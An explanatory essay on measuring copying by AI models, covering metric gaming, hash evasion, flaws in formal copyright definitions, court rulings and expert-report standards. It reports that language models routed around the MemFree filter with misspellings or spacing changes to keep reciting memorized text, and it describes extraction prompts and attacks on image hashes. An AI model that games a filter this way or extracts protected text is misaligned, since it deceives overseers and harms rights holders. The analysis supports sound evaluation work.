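COPYBENCH, PSALM and CopyJudge all start with a known reference work. Gupta and Pruthi show how much harder the task is without one. Their 13 experts found uncredited borrowing in 12 of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts rated seven of the 12 as direct copies of methods from one or two papers, and the other five as mixtures of two or three earlier methods. One proposal called an earlier paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph," but each step of the method matched. The same proposal had been a showcase example in a previous study, and that study's expert reviewers did not notice the borrowing. They were assessing the proposal's novelty and had not been looking for a source.

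Automated tools mostly missed these cases. OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million research papers, suggested four or five related papers for each of the 12 documents but found the true source for only one. The software that wrote the proposals also used a language model to search for similar papers and compare the closest ones with each draft. This check rejected only about 1 percent of drafts, and all the documents that the experts rated as direct copies had passed a check of this kind.

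In the researchers' test on deliberately disguised papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was better at recognizing a copy than at finding its source. It recognized 88.8 percent of the papers when given the source, 51.3 percent when it had to find the source through an academic search engine, and 1.3 percent from memory alone. GPT-4o recognized 32.7 percent from memory, perhaps because it had written the disguised versions itself.

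Gupta and Pruthi call these figures accuracy, but they are recall, because every paper in the test was plagiarized. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. Testing whether a model that recognizes 89 percent of copies can also recognize honest work would require adding pairs of papers on the same topic in which neither borrowed from the other. For a copyright test, some of these pairs should share a method but describe it in their own words, since a judge of copyright infringement should not flag those.

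## Checking whether a metric can be gamed

Most of the error rates given so far come from outputs that nobody had adjusted to get a low score. Once a platform uses a metric to block uploads, or a company uses one to report how much its model copies, people have a reason to adjust outputs. Gaming a metric means getting a better score without reducing the copying it is meant to track, whether or not anyone intends to cheat. A person can disguise a copy, a developer can optimize a model against the metric, and a model can satisfy a formal definition of "no copying" and still copy.

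### Near-copies that pass an exact-match filter

A filter that blocks ten-word runs would block a copy of the sentence "the old keeper lit the lamp and waited for the last boat." It would allow the same sentence with "watched" in place of "waited," because the longest shared run is only seven words. Someone who changed every tenth word of a novel would keep 90 percent of it and pass the filter.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested how much copying such a filter lets through. Before the model adds a token, their filter, MemFree, checks whether that token would complete a ten-token run from the training data. If it would, the model has to pick a different one. To keep the lookup fast, the researchers stored only runs that occurred at least ten times in the data, so the filter doesn't block rarer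 text.

They gave GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data, the first 50 tokens of training passages. They then compared the next 50 tokens each model generated with the originals using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared short runs of words. With the filter on, similarity stayed at around 0.6 for models of every size. Larger models scored much higher without it, so the filter reduced copying. Some filtered outputs were still close copies with only a few tokens changed, though many of these were lists of numbers.

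The models got past the filter without any help. When MemFree blocked the most likely token, a model sometimes made a change that a reader would hardly notice (a misspelling, different spacing or "&" for "and") and then continued the memorized passage.

In 2022, GitHub's Copilot still produced widely duplicated code with different capitalization, small errors or altered spacing, even with its filter set to block matches with public code. Ippolito and colleagues also got it to reproduce a famous function by changing the style of the request. GitHub now says most Copilot products block near matches too, so the current filter may work better.

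It's hard to say how many near-copies an exact-match test misses. When Ippolito and colleagues counted unfiltered outputs with a BLEU score above 0.75 as copies, they found up to twice as many as with exact matching. They chose 0.75 by looking at examples and warn that people might not see all of these outputs as copies.

### Deliberate attacks on image hashes

Mirroring or cropping a picture often defeats an older perceptual hash. Newer hashes, which use neural networks, handle such edits better, but an attacker can make small changes to a picture designed to alter its hash. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these newer systems, including SSCD. Attackers who knew everything about the network nearly always succeeded. Those without access to its internals succeeded about a fifth of the time on average, and nearly three-quarters of the time against SSCD.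 SSCD's error rates on ordinary edits are therefore a poor guide to how well it resists deliberate attacks.

The researchers' defense cut the average success rates to about 12 percent and 1 percent. It compares pictures repeatedly with random noise added. It also slightly alters each reference picture before publication, which can't help pictures already in circulation. With the defense, SSCD missed 23.6 percent of copies with ordinary edits, up from 0.5 percent, mainly because of cropping and rotation. A platform that sees far more casual copying than deliberate evasion might therefore catch fewer copies with the defense than without it.

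A low evasion rate can also be meaningless, because a hash that matches everything can't be evaded. One hash in the study, C-PDQ, had an evasion rate of zero with the defense, but in the configuration tested it also matched every pair of unrelated pictures.

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion about PhotoDNA, PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They argue that earlier studies let attackers distort pictures too much or make too many attempts. Under tighter limits, no attack on PDQ succeeded on more than one of 100 pictures. But their strongest attack on PhotoDNA succeeded on about nine pictures in ten, which is hard to reconcile with their description of all three hashes as notably robust.

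The PDQ figure also depends on a strict definition of success, under which an attack had to change more than 30 percent of the hash, or at least 77 of PDQ's 256 bits. A platform with a 30-bit threshold would miss a copy after a much smaller change, so the evasion rate there could be well above 1 percent.

An attacker can also try to make a picture match an unrelated one, which researchers call forcing a collision. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) used full access to the NeuralHash network to force collisions for about 90 percent of 10,000 pictures. Madden and colleagues did not use that kind of access and forced none under a strict threshold. In a copyright system, a forced collision could lead to a claim against someone who had copied nothing, so a person should compare the two pictures before the platform acts on a match.

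### Less literal copying, the same plots

Developers can lower a metric's score without disguising anything. Chen and colleagues added MemFree to several models and tested them with COPYBENCH, their benchmark for literal copying and the copying of events and characters.

| Model | Literal copying | Copied events | Copied characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
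| Llama 2 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 70B with MemFree | 0.3% | 3.8% | 10.9% |

A developer who measured only literal copying could report that the filter had cut Llama 3's copying by 94 percent. The number of stories with copied events rose by about five out of 1,770, so the filter probably had no effect on plot copying.

The literal copying rates also depend on COPYBENCH's threshold, a ROUGE-L of 0.8. An output whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would no longer count as literal copying, although a reader might still call it a copy.

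Training models to follow instructions had mixed effects on copying. Llama 3 70B did less of all three kinds after this training. For Mixtral, another open-weight model, the rate of literal copying fell from 1.0 to 0.1 percent and that of character copying from 6.9 to 2.9 percent, but event copying rose from 1.3 to 2.0 percent. The trained version of Mixtral also wrote more fluent stories, which may have contained more recognizable events.

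### Training directly on the evaluation score

Wang and colleagues evaluated image metrics on D-Rep with two scores. One was the correlation with human labels. The other, relative deviation, measures how far a prediction is from the label:

relative deviation = average of (distance between predicted and human level ÷ largest possible distance for that human level)

If people rate a pair at level 3, the worst possible prediction is 0, which is three levels away. A prediction of 2 is one level away, so its relative deviation is 1/3, or 33 percent, where lower values are better.

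The researchers trained one network to reduce relative deviation and another to raise correlation, and compared both with their own method. They also averaged each network's scores for the 100 confirmed full replications, where the maximum score is 1. The first row of the table is not from the paper. It shows results for a program that always answers "level 3," assuming the test pairs have the same mix of levels as the whole collection.

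| Method | Correlation | Relative deviation | Average score for full replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Always answer level 3* | – | about 30.7% | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, not trained on the labels | 0.390 | 32.9% | 0.766 |
| Trained to reduce deviation | 0.151 | 29.9% | 0.795 |
| Trained to raise correlation | 0.544 | 40.1% | 0.598 |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 0.563 | 25.6% | 0.831 |

The network trained to reduce deviation scored better than DINOv2 on deviation, but it beat a program that doesn't use the pictures by less than a percentage point. Its correlation was far below DINOv2's, so anyone comparing only deviation scores would have chosen the wrong network.

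The test in the last column would not have exposed the problem. Every pair in it was a full replication, so a program that gave every pair the top score would have been right every time.

The network trained for correlation had a worse deviation than the constant answer. It gave full replications an average score equivalent to about level 3, one level below the usual threshold for replication, so it would miss many copies even though it could put pairs in a reasonable order.

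### When the judge also guides the changes

Liu and colleagues used their system, CopyJudge, to reduce copying as well as detect it. They took 200 images that a version of Stable Diffusion had memorized, along with the prompts that produced them. CopyJudge scored each output and explained the score, and a language model used this feedback to rewrite the prompt for up to ten rounds. The average infringement score fell from 0.869 to 0.468. With an earlier method that changes prompts without CopyJudge's feedback, the average was 0.605.

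CopyJudge both guided the changes and scored the results. The new pictures may have copied less, or they may have copied in ways that CopyJudge doesn't detect. It probably misses many copies, since it missed about half of those in D-Rep.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a copy will pass by chance. If a judge misses 10 percent of copies at random, and a program rewrites a prompt ten times without reducing the copying, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of the ten pictures will pass. A program that stops at the first passing score would then report a success.

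Some of the improvement is probably real, because earlier research had found that small changes to a prompt can stop a model from reproducing a memorized picture. But Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of the changed pictures, so we don't know how many of the 200 a viewer would still call copies. We can't tell from the average score of 0.468, because it could mean that every picture ended up moderately similar to its source, or that about half were still near-copies and the rest had nothing in common with theirs. The comparison with the earlier method is also uneven, since only the new method had CopyJudge's feedback.

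The researchers used CLIP to measure how well the new pictures fitted the original prompts. The score fell from 31.65 to 28.31, so the changes gave users pictures that matched their prompts less closely. The score helps detect a system that avoids copying by drawing something irrelevant, but it doesn't measure copying.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning to search for starting noise (the random values from which an image generator begins) that led to lower CopyJudge scores. Combined with prompt rewriting, this cut the average score for pictures of cartoon characters from 0.810 to 0.350. The reward depended only on CopyJudge's score, so a picture that still copied but scored low was rewarded as much as one that no longer copied and got the same score.

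### Text that was "not in the training data"

A developer may claim that a model cannot have copied a text because the text was not in its training data. That claim depends on what counts as being in the data. Under a common definition, a text is in a dataset if it shares at least one run of n tokens with any document there, which seems like a strict test of the developer's claim.

Liu and colleagues, a different group from CopyJudge's, showed that a model can complete texts that fall outside this definition. Their retrained model could still complete about 40 percent of the deleted passages, but the figure fell to about 1 percent when they also deleted text with shorter shared runs. Some of the remaining completions were simple patterns, such as counting, which a model can continue without having seen that text, so a successful completion doesn't always show copying either.

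They then deliberately got around the definition by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model on training sets they had built to share no n-token run with a chosen text. The model could then complete the text word for word or nearly so, and this worked for six texts. Some of the training sets contained many overlapping pieces of the text, each shorter than n tokens. A developer who used one could truthfully say that, under the n-gram definition, the text was not in the training data.

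Liu and colleagues think the underlying problem is that the definition ignores what the person who prepared the data knew, rather than the choice of n. Cutting a text into such pieces requires having the whole text, so the developer would have had access to it whatever the n-gram test found.

### Near access-freeness

Near access-freeness is a more ambitious definition, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023 as a basis for provable copyright protection. It compares a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a particular work. For any prompt, it guarantees that:

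chance that the model copies the work ≤ 2ᵏ × chance that the safe model copies the work

Here "copies" means producing something substantially similar to the work, and k limits how much the two models can differ. If k is 10 and the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of copying a novel, the real model's chance is at most about one in a million. This resembles the legal defense of independent creation, because a model that behaves almost as if it had never seen the novel should rarely copy it.

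Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy this definition and still let users obtain training data word for word. One reason is that the guarantee covers each prompt separately. Cohen constructs a model that reveals k bits of its training data with every answer. At 10 bits per answer, a user could recover a 10,000-character text (80,000 bits) with 8,000 prompts, without knowing anything about the text beforehand. Cohen calls a model that allows this "tainted."

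A single prompt can be enough to make a model copy a work despite a guarantee of near access-freeness, if the prompt depends on the work. The guarantee is useful only when the safe model is very unlikely to copy, which is reasonable to assume only if the prompt is unrelated to the work. Cohen shows that the main algorithm for achieving near access-freeness can return a model that recites a work when a user describes the work's ideas, provided that no other work has the same ideas. Copyright does not protect ideas, so the user would have supplied none of the protected expression.

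These proofs use training methods constructed to make the definition fail. They show that the definition can't guarantee protection, but not how often an ordinary model that satisfied it would copy, and Cohen accepts that the definition may be useful in practice. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi had earlier induced copying in an experimental attack, although they tested a modified version of the algorithm. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann raise a legal objection, pointing out that someone who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

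### Cohen's clean-room definition

Cohen's replacement compares what happens to a user in two settings. In the real one, the user works with the actual model. In the imaginary "clean room," the developer has trained the model without the work in question or anything derived from it. The definition has two numbers, β and κ:

if a user's chance of copying in the clean room is at most β, their chance of copying with the real model is at most κ

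Suppose β is one in a million and κ is one in a thousand. Someone who asks for a story about a lighthouse would almost never reproduce a particular novel in the clean room, so the guarantee limits their chance of reproducing it with the real model to one in a thousand. Someone who pastes in a chapter and asks the model to repeat it would copy in either setting, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Cohen aims to protect "blameless" users, whose own behavior did not cause the copying. The definition applies to everything a user does with the model, so splitting an attack across thousands of prompts doesn't evade it. Under mild assumptions, no tainted model meets the definition.

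Cohen proves that developers can meet this definition with differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any one item in the data can affect the model. The proof requires a "golden" dataset, from which the developer has removed duplicated copyrighted material. Building such a dataset for a large model would be very difficult, because quotations and adaptations of a popular novel appear all over the web. Differential privacy also tends to make models worse, and Ippolito and colleagues noted in 2022 that no leading large language model used it.

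Even a perfect clean-room guarantee wouldn't settle what counts as substantially similar. Cohen deliberately doesn't define substantial similarity, and says readers may take it to mean the opinion of a typical judge or jury. If a developer used a metric for literal copying instead, the guarantee would cover only literal copying.

### A test for gaming

Suppose a developer reports that a new filter or training method has halved a model's copying score. Three checks would show whether copying has fallen too:

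1. Measure copying with a second metric that played no part in developing the change.
2. Have people rate outputs from before and after the change without knowing which are which.
3. Search for copies among the outputs that the original metric scored low.

The second metric should be able to detect copying that the original misses. After a filter blocks ten-token runs, counting eight-token runs would reveal some near-copies but no retold plots, so COPYBENCH's event count would be better. The developer should choose the metric before seeing any results. If the developer later uses the metric's scores to pick between versions of the model, those scores are no longer independent evidence, and the next test will need a different metric.

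For CopyJudge's 200 memorized pictures, the human check could pair each source with both the original output and the changed one. Researchers would shuffle these 400 pairs with perhaps 100 unrelated pairs and hide CopyJudge's scores from the raters. If raters called 180 of the original outputs copies and 170 of the changed ones, most of the fall in CopyJudge's score would have come from pictures that scored lower but were still copies. If they called only 60 of the changed outputs copies, the method would clearly have reduced copying. The unrelated pairs would show whether raters were calling pictures copies too readily. Raters should also say whether each picture fits the original request, because a model could avoid copying by returning blank pictures.

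Reviewers need a large sample to search for copies among low-scoring outputs. If they check 300 at random and find none, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. In a million such outputs, that could mean 10,000 copies. Reviewers can find copies faster by starting with outputs just below the threshold and those with high scores on the second metric, but they should report these results separately because these outputs don't represent the rest.

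Reviewers can also miss a copy if they don't know its source. To find out how often this happens, a researcher could secretly add 50 disguised copies of known works to the sample. If the reviewers found only 20 of them, their failure to find any other copies would be weak evidence that there were none.

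## Using similarity measurements in court

In a lawsuit, each side has a reason to choose the prompts, metric and threshold that help its case. Judges in recent AI cases have mostly compared works by reading them side by side, without relying on a similarity score. How someone obtained an output has often mattered as much as how closely it matched the original work.

### Nine song lyrics in Munich

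GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer." The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) describes in its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), how GEMA's lawyers tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They asked ChatGPT for a song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus, the first verse or the second verse. ChatGPT answered without searching the web, and its answers contained altered versions of the lyrics.

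Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. The court found the lyrics clearly recognizable in the outputs and ruled out coincidence because they were so long and complex. It accepted that comparing outputs with training data can prove memorization if the prompts are simple and the text is long enough, but it did not say how long. The lack of a threshold hardly matters when a model reproduces several verses of a song, though it would if the model had produced only one line.

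OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying its prompts repeatedly. To show how much a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted a riddle with 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer. The tasks included multiplying 6 by 6 and giving the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup (Neuer, which also means "new"). Together, the answers formed two lines from "Atemlos" and two from "36 Grad," another of the nine songs. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA, because GEMA's few simple questions were nothing like it. A model that had never seen either song could solve the riddle, but it could not work out several verses from a title.

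GEMA's prompts weren't entirely neutral. Some tests used customized versions of ChatGPT with instructions describing it as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. Such instructions, which ordinary users rarely write, may have made the model more likely to recite lyrics. But they contained none of the lyrics, so they weren't the source of the words.

The two sides also disagreed about how consistently ChatGPT produced the lyrics. A count of successful and failed attempts would have helped settle this. One long, accurate output can be enough to show memorization, but it can't show how often users receive the lyrics.

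The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the company controlled the models. A user who provokes an output can become responsible instead, but the court held that simple prompts like GEMA's don't shift responsibility. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court, so the ruling isn't final.

GEMA had also argued that a court should ask only whether protected parts of a lyric are recognizable in the output, without comparing the overall impression of the two texts. In December 2025, a few weeks after the Munich judgment, the EU Court of Justice adopted a similar test in *Mio* and *Konektra*, two joined cases about furniture designs. It held that infringement depends on whether the later product recognizably reproduces creative elements of the protected work, not on whether the two give the same overall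 impression.

The EU test differs from the Ninth Circuit's intrinsic test, in which jurors compare the "total concept and feel" of two works. This difference also affects the choice of metric. An embedding of a whole picture comes closer to measuring overall impression, so it could miss one recognizable creative element in an otherwise new design. Comparing separate parts would fit the EU test better, but someone would still have to decide which parts are creative.

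### Fifty words in *Kadrey*

According to Lemley and Cooper, two American rulings from June 2025, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, held that copying books to train a language model was fair use. In *Kadrey*, the judge stressed that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

How much text Meta's Llama models could reproduce was relevant to that harm, since a model that reproduces a book might replace it. Judge Vince Chhabria found that even prompts designed to extract training text could not make Llama produce more than 50 words of any of the authors' books, counting punctuation marks as words. He considered this too little to matter.

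Near-verbatim recall has a 100-word minimum, so it would count a 50-word passage as zero. Fifty words are less than 0.1 percent of a 90,000-word novel, but they could be a whole verse of a song, so the same minimum could have excluded a much larger share of a work in the GEMA case.

The finding also covers only the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues extracted very little of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B, but nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. Another author could therefore bring much stronger evidence against the same model.

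The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Anthropic's Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, so the judge had no outputs to compare with the books. Ahmed and colleagues published their extraction of nearly complete books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet only in 2026. The ruling therefore does not show how a court would treat such evidence.

### Summaries, sequels and book covers

Extraction tests would miss much of what George R. R. Martin and other authors alleged against OpenAI in New York. They claimed that ChatGPT infringed their copyrights by producing summaries of their books and outlines for sequels. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the claim, arguing that a summary can't be substantially similar to a full-length book. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that the judge refused because even a condensed version may take protected expression, such as character development,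 story structure and specific plot elements. A reasonable jury could find infringement if a summary captures the author's selection and arrangement of these elements.

At this stage a judge asks only whether the claim could succeed, so the ruling doesn't establish that any summary infringed. But it does show the danger of relying on a metric for literal copying. GPT-4.1's retelling of Martin's *A Game of Thrones* scored zero for near-verbatim recall, yet a claim over a retelling like it could still reach a jury.

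Another New York judge declined to set a numerical threshold in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, in which news publishers alleged that Cohere's AI system produced word-for-word copies of articles, close paraphrases, and summaries that replaced the originals. According to Ervin Cohen & Jessup, the judge would not treat the percentage of copied text as decisive, because a short passage can infringe if it takes the "heart" of a work. An expert who testified that only a small percentage of an article matched would therefore still have to identify the matching text.

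Courts require some comparison with a particular work. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California judge dismissed authors' claim that every output of a model infringes merely because the model was trained on their books. In July 2026, a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to derive covers for Sandra Brown's novels from his artwork. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers.

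Early dismissal may be especially valuable to defendants in AI cases. In Avery and Schuster's experiment, lay people found more infringement when they believed an AI had made a picture. A judge who dismisses a weak claim keeps it from jurors who might share that bias, although the judge could have it too.

### A judge compares 2,830 headnotes

The most detailed comparison in these cases involved text that people had written. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that adds headnotes, or short summaries of points of law, to judges' opinions. Ross Intelligence, a competitor, trained a search tool on legal questions that a contractor's lawyers had written using those headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued over the copying of headnotes into the questions.

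A question might resemble a headnote only because both repeat the judge's opinion, which is not copyrighted. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Bibas (2025) therefore compared each question with both the headnote and the opinion. If the question was closer to the headnote, he treated this as strong circumstantial evidence of copying. Ritti reports in *Flattened fair use factors fall flat with US judge* that, at an earlier hearing, the judge had seemed surprised that nobody had given him such a comparison after four years of litigation.

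The real headnotes and questions are under seal, so Bibas invented an example from the *Feist* opinion. His question and headnote share the words "that the work was independently created and has some minimal degree of creativity." The opinion contains most of these words too, but with other words between them. Bibas did not use a metric, but the measures of shared wording can be calculated for his example:

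| | Question and headnote | Question and opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run | 13 words | 6 words |
| Five-word overlap | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.46 |

*Anchored Decoding* uses a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.4, under which the question would count as a copy of both texts. The gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone, because it separates the headnote's own wording from wording that any summary of the opinion might repeat. The same approach could help when an output and a news article both draw on the same press release.

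Bibas ruled on 2,830 of the 21,787 headnotes that Thomson Reuters had accused Ross of copying. He chose them because Ross's own expert had said that the questions closely resembled the headnotes, while the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. He found infringement of 2,243, or 79 percent, subject to a later check that their copyrights had not expired. Because he selected the headnotes this way, the percentage isn't an estimate of how often the contractor's lawyers copied.

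The judge also set a high threshold, ruling for Thomson Reuters only where he thought no reasonable jury could disagree. In metric terms, he favored precision over recall. He left the other 587 headnotes for trial and did not clear Ross of copying any of them.

Ross argued that headnotes are so thinly protected that only a virtually identical question could infringe. Bibas rejected a separate test for thin protection but agreed that the less protected expression a work contains, the more similar a copy must be. American law judges similarity from the viewpoint of an ordinary user, and Bibas reasoned that he was an ordinary user of headnotes because he was a lawyer and judge. He did not report whether a second reader would have picked the same 2,243 headnotes, so there is no kappa or other measure of how consistent the judgments were.

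Whether the headnotes deserved protection was more disputed. In 2023, Bibas thought a headnote's originality depended on how much its wording overlapped with the opinion. He changed his mind in 2025, comparing an editor who selects a passage from an opinion to a sculptor who decides what to cut from a block of marble. On this view, even a word-for-word excerpt can be original. He still left such excerpts for trial, because a question that matches the excerpt also matches the opinion.

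In *Some Comments on Today's Thomson Reuters v. Ross Copyright Ruling*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that headnotes are usually too short for copyright to protect and must stay faithful to the opinion, so people writing them independently would produce much the same text. If he is right, a close match between two headnotes is also weaker evidence of copying than a close match between two stories. Researchers could test this by asking several lawyers to summarize the same opinions without looking at Westlaw and measuring how similar the summaries are.

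The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Ross did not dispute on appeal that the contractor had copied headnotes, so the court did not have to decide whether Bibas had compared the texts correctly. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

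The appeals court noted that Ross's tool was not generative AI, since it only returned passages from existing opinions. Copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test almost immediately whether the ruling applies to other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

### Whether the model is itself a copy

Comparing an output with a work doesn't settle whether the model contains an unlawful copy of the work. The answer affects what a developer has to do after losing a case. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in ChatGPT's outputs and in the models themselves. An output filter might satisfy the first part of the order but would leave the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI told the court that removing a particular text from a trained model was not yet possible. GEMA replied that OpenAI could train a new model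 on data without duplicates, or buy licenses.

Under German law, a copy is any physical form of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with a device. LG München I held that the models met this definition because they could generate recognizable versions of the lyrics. OpenAI said a model contains only statistical patterns and stores no particular text. The court considered the storage method irrelevant. It pointed out that an MP3 is a copy of a song even though compression discards some of the sound, and that some JPEG files spread a picture's information throughout the file.

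On July 31, 2026, the same court applied this reasoning to music in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, whose AI generates songs. The court treated the ability to get a song out of the model as evidence that the model contained a copy. The disputed songs included "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young," and n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) describes the alleged copies as barely distinguishable from the originals. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the trade union newsletter The Freelance, reports that the court found infringement in Suno's training, its model and its outputs.

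In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its copyright claim over the outputs during the trial, so the judge did not decide whether any generated picture copied a photograph.

The courts in the Suno case and *Getty* reasoned differently, and The Freelance sees the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of *Getty*. But the courts also had different evidence. GEMA could show the court a recognizable output for each lyric. According to Haviv and colleagues, Getty's tests got the model to reproduce Getty's trademark with prompts that matched the grammar and structure of real Getty captions. A trademark in a generated picture suggests that the model learned from Getty's images, but it doesn't show that the model can reproduce any particular photograph.

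When Lemley and Cooper wrote their 2026 article, no American court had decided whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. Judges had rejected the broader claim that a model is an unlawful adaptation of every work in its training data. At a hearing in *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria said the idea of putting the Llama model next to Sarah Silverman's book and calling the two similar "makes my head explode" (quoted in *The rare bug is an existential threat*). A court could avoid this problem by comparing the book with the text that the model can produce, but the answer would then depend on how hard someone is allowed to try to produce it.

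Cooper and Grimmelmann regard a model that has memorized a work as a copy of it. Filtering the model's outputs would not change this, because the weights would still hold the text. Haviv and colleagues object that extraction relies on the user's prior knowledge. They compare a model to a hard drive from which someone has deleted a file. An expert may be able to rebuild the file with special techniques and prior knowledge, but the drive no longer stores an ordinary copy. They also point out that researchers can reconstruct a picture from scans of a viewer's brain, with software filling in missing details, and nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

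The comparison to a deleted file is fair when a researcher supplies half a book to recover the rest, but it fits GEMA's tests poorly, because a song title and a few ordinary questions were enough to produce the lyrics. The brain-scan example shows that software can add details that were never in the scan, but a language model that outputs several verses of a song when given its title can only have got them from its training.

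Lemley and Cooper take a position between these two. They find little help in the copyright statute or earlier cases, because courts have never had to decide whether information that only might produce a copy is itself a copy. They predict that courts will look at how the model behaves and find a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

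Lemley has represented the defendants in *Kadrey*, *Bartz* and *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by artists. He and Cooper disclose this and say that he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper also co-wrote the article with Grimmelmann, so the forecast doesn't come only from someone who has defended AI companies.

Their test would probably count *Harry Potter* as copied in Llama 3.1 70B, although a judge might not call Cooper and colleagues' special search method straightforward. A passage that takes 100,000 attempts to extract would be a much weaker case. Courts would have to decide how many attempts are too many, whether the user may already have part of the text, and whether to test the model with its safeguards on. A company could make a work harder to extract by adding a filter, so the same weights might count as a copy on one service but not on another.

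### What an expert report should state

An expert who measures copying for a court should report enough for the other side to repeat the test. This includes the exact wording of the prompts, any hidden or custom instructions, the model's version and settings, the date, whether web search was on, and whether anyone bypassed a safeguard. The report should also include failed attempts and any prompts the expert tried and abandoned, because a screenshot of a successful output doesn't show whether the test succeeded once in 200 attempts or 190 times.

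The second matter is what information about the work the tester gave the model. A title reveals much less than a caption, a plot summary or the first half of a passage. The expert should mark any words in the output that also appeared in the prompt and say whether a model that had never seen the work could have produced the rest. Running the same test on similar works published after the model's training ended would help answer that question.

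For example, an expert might ask a model for a song's lyrics by title 200 times, with web search off, and find at least 40 consecutive words of the song in 62 of the replies. The expert might then make the same request 20 times for each of ten songs released after the model was trained, and find no match of that length. These hypothetical results would be strong evidence that the model had memorized the first song. They would not show how often users receive its lyrics, because most users never ask for them.

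An expert's report should explain how the metric works, including its units, how it treats punctuation and small changes, and the shortest match it counts. The expert should choose the threshold before seeing the results, or say that they chose it afterward, and should show how the result changes at other thresholds. For text, the report should give the length of the longest match, the share of the output that matches, and the share of the work that matches. If the expert says that a score means people would see copying, the report should include error rates from pairs of works that people have judged and that resemble the works in the case. Error rates from edited photographs, for instance, are weak evidence of how accurate the metric is for redrawn cartoon characters.

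The expert's report should also list the unprotected facts, stock phrases and common elements that the expert removed, give a reason for each, and show the results before and after removal. If the output and the work might share a source, the expert should compare both with that source, as Bibas did with the judicial opinions. The expert should assess any original combination of ordinary elements separately.

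In an American case, the expert should also state in the report whether the measurement addresses copying itself or substantial similarity, which ordinary observers usually decide. The expert can show the jury what remains after filtering out unprotected elements, but no similarity score can determine whether the output copies too much.

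## Applying the same checks to AI safety evaluations

A copying score is a proxy, something people measure because the property they care about is harder to measure. Safety researchers also depend on proxies, since experts can't read every answer a model gives. A proxy fails when its score misleads people about the property it stands in for.

Some proxies are imprecise from the start. Five-word overlap misses paraphrases even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Other proxies work fairly well until someone optimizes for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Researchers can allow for an imprecise proxy by measuring its error rates, but those rates may no longer apply after optimization because the outputs have changed. For example, a model may start making small substitutions when a filter blocks ten-word runs.

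### Copyright in a safety benchmark

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) treats copying as one kind of misuse. It has 510 harmful requests for testing how easily attackers can get a model to misbehave, and 100 of them ask for copyrighted text, such as passages from books or song lyrics. A program splits the original text into overlapping chunks, hashes them and uses MinHash to look for close matches in the model's output. The attack succeeds if the program finds a match.

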